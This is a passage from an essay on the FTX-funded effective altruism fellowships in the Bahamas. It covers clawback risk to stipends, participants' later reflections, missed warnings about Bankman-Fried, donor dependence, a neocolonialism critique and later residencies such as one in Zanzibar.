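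A preference claim covers debts that the company paid in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, or in the year before if the recipient was an insider. FTX's 90-day period began in mid-August 2022, after the first fellows' season, so preference claims probably mattered little to those fellows.

A fraudulent-transfer claim is the more worrying one, because it reaches back two years under federal law and often further under state law. The estate can win by proving either that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or that the company was insolvent at the time and received less than reasonable value in return. The recipient need not have done anything wrong. Someone who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that they gave value for it, which protects a landlord or a caterer much better than it protects someone who received a gift.

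A $10,000 stipend paid in early 2022 falls well within the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Because the foundation wanted fellows to continue their own work, a fellow would have found it hard to argue that FTX received fair value in return. The estate would have had to show whose money it was, and some of the foundation's grants came from accounts that also received customers' deposits. A claim over housing would have been more complicated because the fellow never received any cash. If FTX already owned the condo, the two sides could have disputed how much a few months' stay had cost the company.

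A contested lawsuit over $10,000 could easily cost more than that, especially against someone living abroad. The estate also normally had only two years from the bankruptcy filing, until 11 November 2024, to bring such claims. No fellow is known to have received a demand to repay the stipend or the value of the housing, though some may have settled quietly or returned the money by choice.

Fellows had a real choice to make about the money they had received, because a payment can be legally safe to keep and still have come from a customer who never got it back. Five days after the filing, Kaufman (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, called both the moral and the legal status of past grants unclear. Kaufman had asked for his own pay to be put on hold if it would come from an FTX grant. A fellow who had spent the stipend on groceries in March was in a more awkward position than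 someone who had not yet received their next salary payment.

### What people said afterwards

Nuño Sempere's only known comment on the collapse is that his work for the foundation "went to waste when it evaporated". He doesn't express regret about going to the Bahamas or say whether he noticed anything wrong. He later started a consultancy and used its profits to set up Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate large-scale risks, but he doesn't connect this way of funding it to the collapse.

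In a list of their contributions to FTX, one EA Forum user wrote that in late 2021 and early 2022 they had "implicitly and explicitly encouraged EAs to visit FTX in the Bahamas". They thought it quite possible that some people went because of them. They had also tried to make the visits less risky, and had encouraged programmers they knew to work at FTX. They weren't sure what reasoning error had led them to bet on the company.

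The same user admitted the more specific mistake of implying that the financial uncertainty ended once a donation reached someone's bank account, when it could still be clawed back. Another user replied that this risk was unusual, since it took a massive fraud and a total collapse to produce it. This seems a fair defence of the promoter, who had tried to reduce the risks they could see and could hardly have been expected to warn people about bankruptcy law before they travelled to the Bahamas.

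Did living near FTX give anyone a warning? No fellow has published an answer, so the evidence comes from people in roughly similar positions:

- Fortune interviewed a believer in effective altruism called Christine, whom FTX housed first in a four-star hotel and then in a $6.75 million apartment. Everything she saw suggested that Bankman-Fried "was doing good for the public".
- The visitor who wrote *A personal reflection on SBF* had heard from friends that Bankman-Fried was ruthless and broke informal agreements. Days before the bankruptcy, when a trader asked whether he had stolen customers' money, the visitor still said that this would be a surprise.
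- A former Alameda colleague, commenting on the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, recalled liking Bankman-Fried at first and making excuses for him during the first month or two of working together.
- A number of FTX employees kept much of their life savings on the exchange or invested in it, according to a commenter on Kaufman's post.

The employees' savings are the most convincing of these, because employees had better access than any fellow and a strong reason to use it. By the colleague's account, even someone working directly with Bankman-Fried took a month or more to become suspicious. A guest who spent the day on unrelated research would probably have needed far longer, since the fraud was in the accounts and working nearby gave no access to them.

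The luxury was easier to see. Devon Fritz, another commenter on the post, was shocked to learn of Bankman-Fried's penthouse and felt naive for having believed the stories about an old car and a beanbag. He thought many EAs who visited the Bahamas must have been inside the penthouse or heard about it, and could have corrected the public image or raised it as a risk to the movement. This is a good point about the honesty of anyone who knew both the stories and the penthouse. The penthouse itself was weak evidence of fraud, since plenty of solvent billionaires own one, but Bankman-Fried had let a false story about his frugality spread, which gave people a reason to check his other stories.

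### Closeness to a donor

The warnings about Bankman-Fried came from people who had worked with him, and most predated the fellowships. MacAskill had heard some of them. In 2018, a group at Alameda tried to buy Bankman-Fried out because they thought he was running the firm badly, and left when he refused. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) writes that people at the time described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return.

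MacAskill gives several reasons why the dispute at Alameda didn't stop him from advising Bankman-Fried's foundation. The main investor involved had continued to invest in Alameda, though less than before. Those who left had expected the firm to fail, but both it and FTX became enormously successful. By 2022 some of the old critics were advising the Future Fund, accepting its grants or trading on FTX. One former employee later wrote that they had "conceded epistemic defeat", and that continuing to criticise Bankman-Fried would have felt like failing to learn from having been wrong.

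A commenter called the critics' return "completely meaningless" as evidence, because dealing with FTX kept them close to its money. The commenter argued that people's salaries depended on not knowing, and that the effect was probably more subconscious than a cover-up. This is persuasive about those who took grants or advisory roles, but less persuasive about the former employees who traded on FTX or kept a large share of their wealth there. They stood to lose their own money if they were wrong, so they most likely did believe that the exchange was safe. However, they had changed their minds only about whether the business would succeed. Its success was little evidence of whether Bankman-Fried could be trusted, which had been part of the complaint.

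A few people kept their doubts about FTX. In November 2021, the month when fellowship applications closed, another commenter on MacAskill's post had put the risk of FTX losing customers' funds at 10% a year, or about 5% over a six-month stay. The commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. They lowered the figure to 5% a year in March 2022 and still lost some savings in the bankruptcy. They had tried to discuss their concerns with others, but many people were busy, uninterested or worried about sharing sensitive information. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave only a 1% chance of any default on customers' funds that year. The forecasters didn't rely on FTX for housing, so dependence on a donor can't fully explain why so few people were concerned.

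Pressure within the movement does seem to have affected what people said publicly about FTX. In the Forum discussion *How could we have avoided this*, one participant described planning to raise Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty and his political activities in a public debate with him. Some of the movement's leaders asked them not to, fearing it would go badly and damage the movement's image. habryka, a prominent Forum user, later described choosing not to share concerns about FTX more widely as one of the worst mistakes of their career. The pressure in that case came from a more respectable motive than money. Requests to wait a week, or to show a draft to the person criticised, sound reasonable one at a time, but together they make criticism so difficult that most people give up.

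The person who had planned the debate also proposed taking money from almost anyone in future but giving no status in return. On this view, if an old mafia boss wants to buy malaria nets, it is better to let him. Others replied that this works for nets but much less well for money that spreads ideas or pays for research, and that recipients can't control how much status a donor gets. *I think I made a mistake to publicly affiliate 80,000 Hours* admits to giving Bankman-Fried such status through publicity.

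The rule would have been hard to apply to the fellowships. A charity can take money from someone it publicly criticises, but a fellow accepted the gift by moving to the donor's town and helping to form a community around his company. Even if a fellow thought no better of Bankman-Fried as a result, the move would still have looked like an endorsement to outsiders.

Kaufman argued that the movement should have been more careful about FTX than its professional investors were, since an investor could write off one bad bet while EA had its reputation and much of its expected funding at stake. Commenters objected that the movement had no access to FTX's accounts. Sequoia, a venture capital firm with far more power to demand them, had still lost $214 million. Both points seem right, and neither implies that individual fellows should have done much investigating. The organisations that planned years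 of work around FTX's money had the best reason to investigate, and they could at least have prepared for losing it.

### The charge of neocolonialism

In 2023, a critic on the EA Forum wrote, in what they called a hot take, that FTX's events and fellowships in the Bahamas "reeked of neocolonialism". By their figures, 90.6% of Bahamians are Black, whereas most EAs are white. The country looks fairly rich, with output of about $40,000 a person after adjusting for prices, but much of its business is tourism and offshore finance, and the critic doubted that most people saw much of the proceeds. They put its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.57, the highest in the Caribbean. They had also never heard anyone talk about recruiting Bahamians into the movement.

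That last complaint is slightly unfair, because commenters on the original announcement had asked for exactly this in 2021. But there is no sign that the foundation acted on their request.

One reply was that the Bahamas seemed glad to have FTX, and that it would be patronising to deny the country the opportunity. The government was certainly glad, but it is less clear whether most Bahamians were, and everyone who welcomed the company was relying on false information. Another person asked the critic to drop the analogy and name the harm, arguing that a word like "neocolonialism" carries over the horror of conquest and forced labour to something that may share few of their features. As an example of a better argument, this person suggested that watching a retreat full of foreigners might make Bahamians feel resentful and less in control of their own country.

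The request to name the harm is good but a little too demanding, because people can reasonably object to outsiders gaining influence over a small country even before that influence has done measurable damage. Ellison had listed political influence among the attractions of the Bahamas, and the critic would have made a stronger case by quoting her than by comparing the races of the two groups.

The reply was that FTX plausibly did harm the Bahamas in the end, even if nobody had expected it to, and there is decent evidence for this. The government had tried hard to attract crypto companies, and Schwartz reported a week after the bankruptcy that FTX's failure could end that plan. Later that month the attorney general, Ryan Pinder, gave a 23-minute speech insisting that the Bahamas "is a nation of laws" and reassuring investors and tourists, according to Fortune (2022). Bahamians who worked for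 FTX lost their employer. However, FTX briefly let residents of the Bahamas withdraw their money at full value while customers elsewhere got nothing, though some of those residents apparently sold digital collectibles at absurd prices and withdrew the proceeds.

The exchange did all of this harm, and it would have been in Nassau with or without the fellows. Nobody in the dispute described a Bahamian whom the fellowships had hurt or helped. The charge of neocolonialism is harsh but arguable against FTX, a foreign company that courted a small state's government and left it to deal with the consequences. Against the fellowships alone, it is mostly a complaint about indifference, and the critic seems to have been right about that.

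### Later residencies

EA residencies continued after FTX collapsed. A 2023 account of a gathering in Zanzibar described the FTX fellowship as perhaps the first EA residency, in which people with related work live and work in one place for one to three months. It also listed residencies in Prague and Mexico City over the previous year and, arguably, the summer of 2022 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

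The Zanzibar residency ran for the first three months of 2023 and brought together people working on Africa's most pressing problems. The account lists 18 residents, though one of them remembered about 15. Anne Nganga, a Kenyan who ran the residency, described the days as fairly structured. Residents did their own work remotely in the morning, had lunch at the coworking space, and usually had three hours of talks, discussions or small conferences in the afternoon.

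Daniel Yu, who ran the African technology company Wasoko, co-founded the residency with Nganga and paid for it. He had moved to Zanzibar and opened an office there the year before, under a government scheme to attract technology firms. As with FTX in the Bahamas, a businessman was paying for EAs to gather in a place his company had recently moved to, with official encouragement. The residency still depended on a single donor, though this isn't a sign that anything was wrong with the money. Nganga expected more scrutiny after FTX's collapse but said they had not changed their plans.

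Nganga praised Fumba, the town where the residents stayed, as the "perfect compromise" between reasonable cost and what they needed. One resident disagreed, writing that Fumba was arguably what they had disliked most and that such a rosy account left out the lessons to be learned. They also thought that the local groups growing in cities such as Abuja and Nairobi were a better measure of the movement's health in Africa than a single fellowship. The same could have been said of Nassau, where the fellowships left no known local group behind, whereas the organisers in Zanzibar planned to start one.

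No organiser of a later residency is known to have credited the Bahamas as a model. The comparison comes from the 2023 account, and organisers could have arrived at the idea separately, since writers' retreats and academic summer schools work in much the same way. FTX may have made the format more familiar to EAs, but after November 2022 an organiser who had borrowed it would have had little reason to say so.
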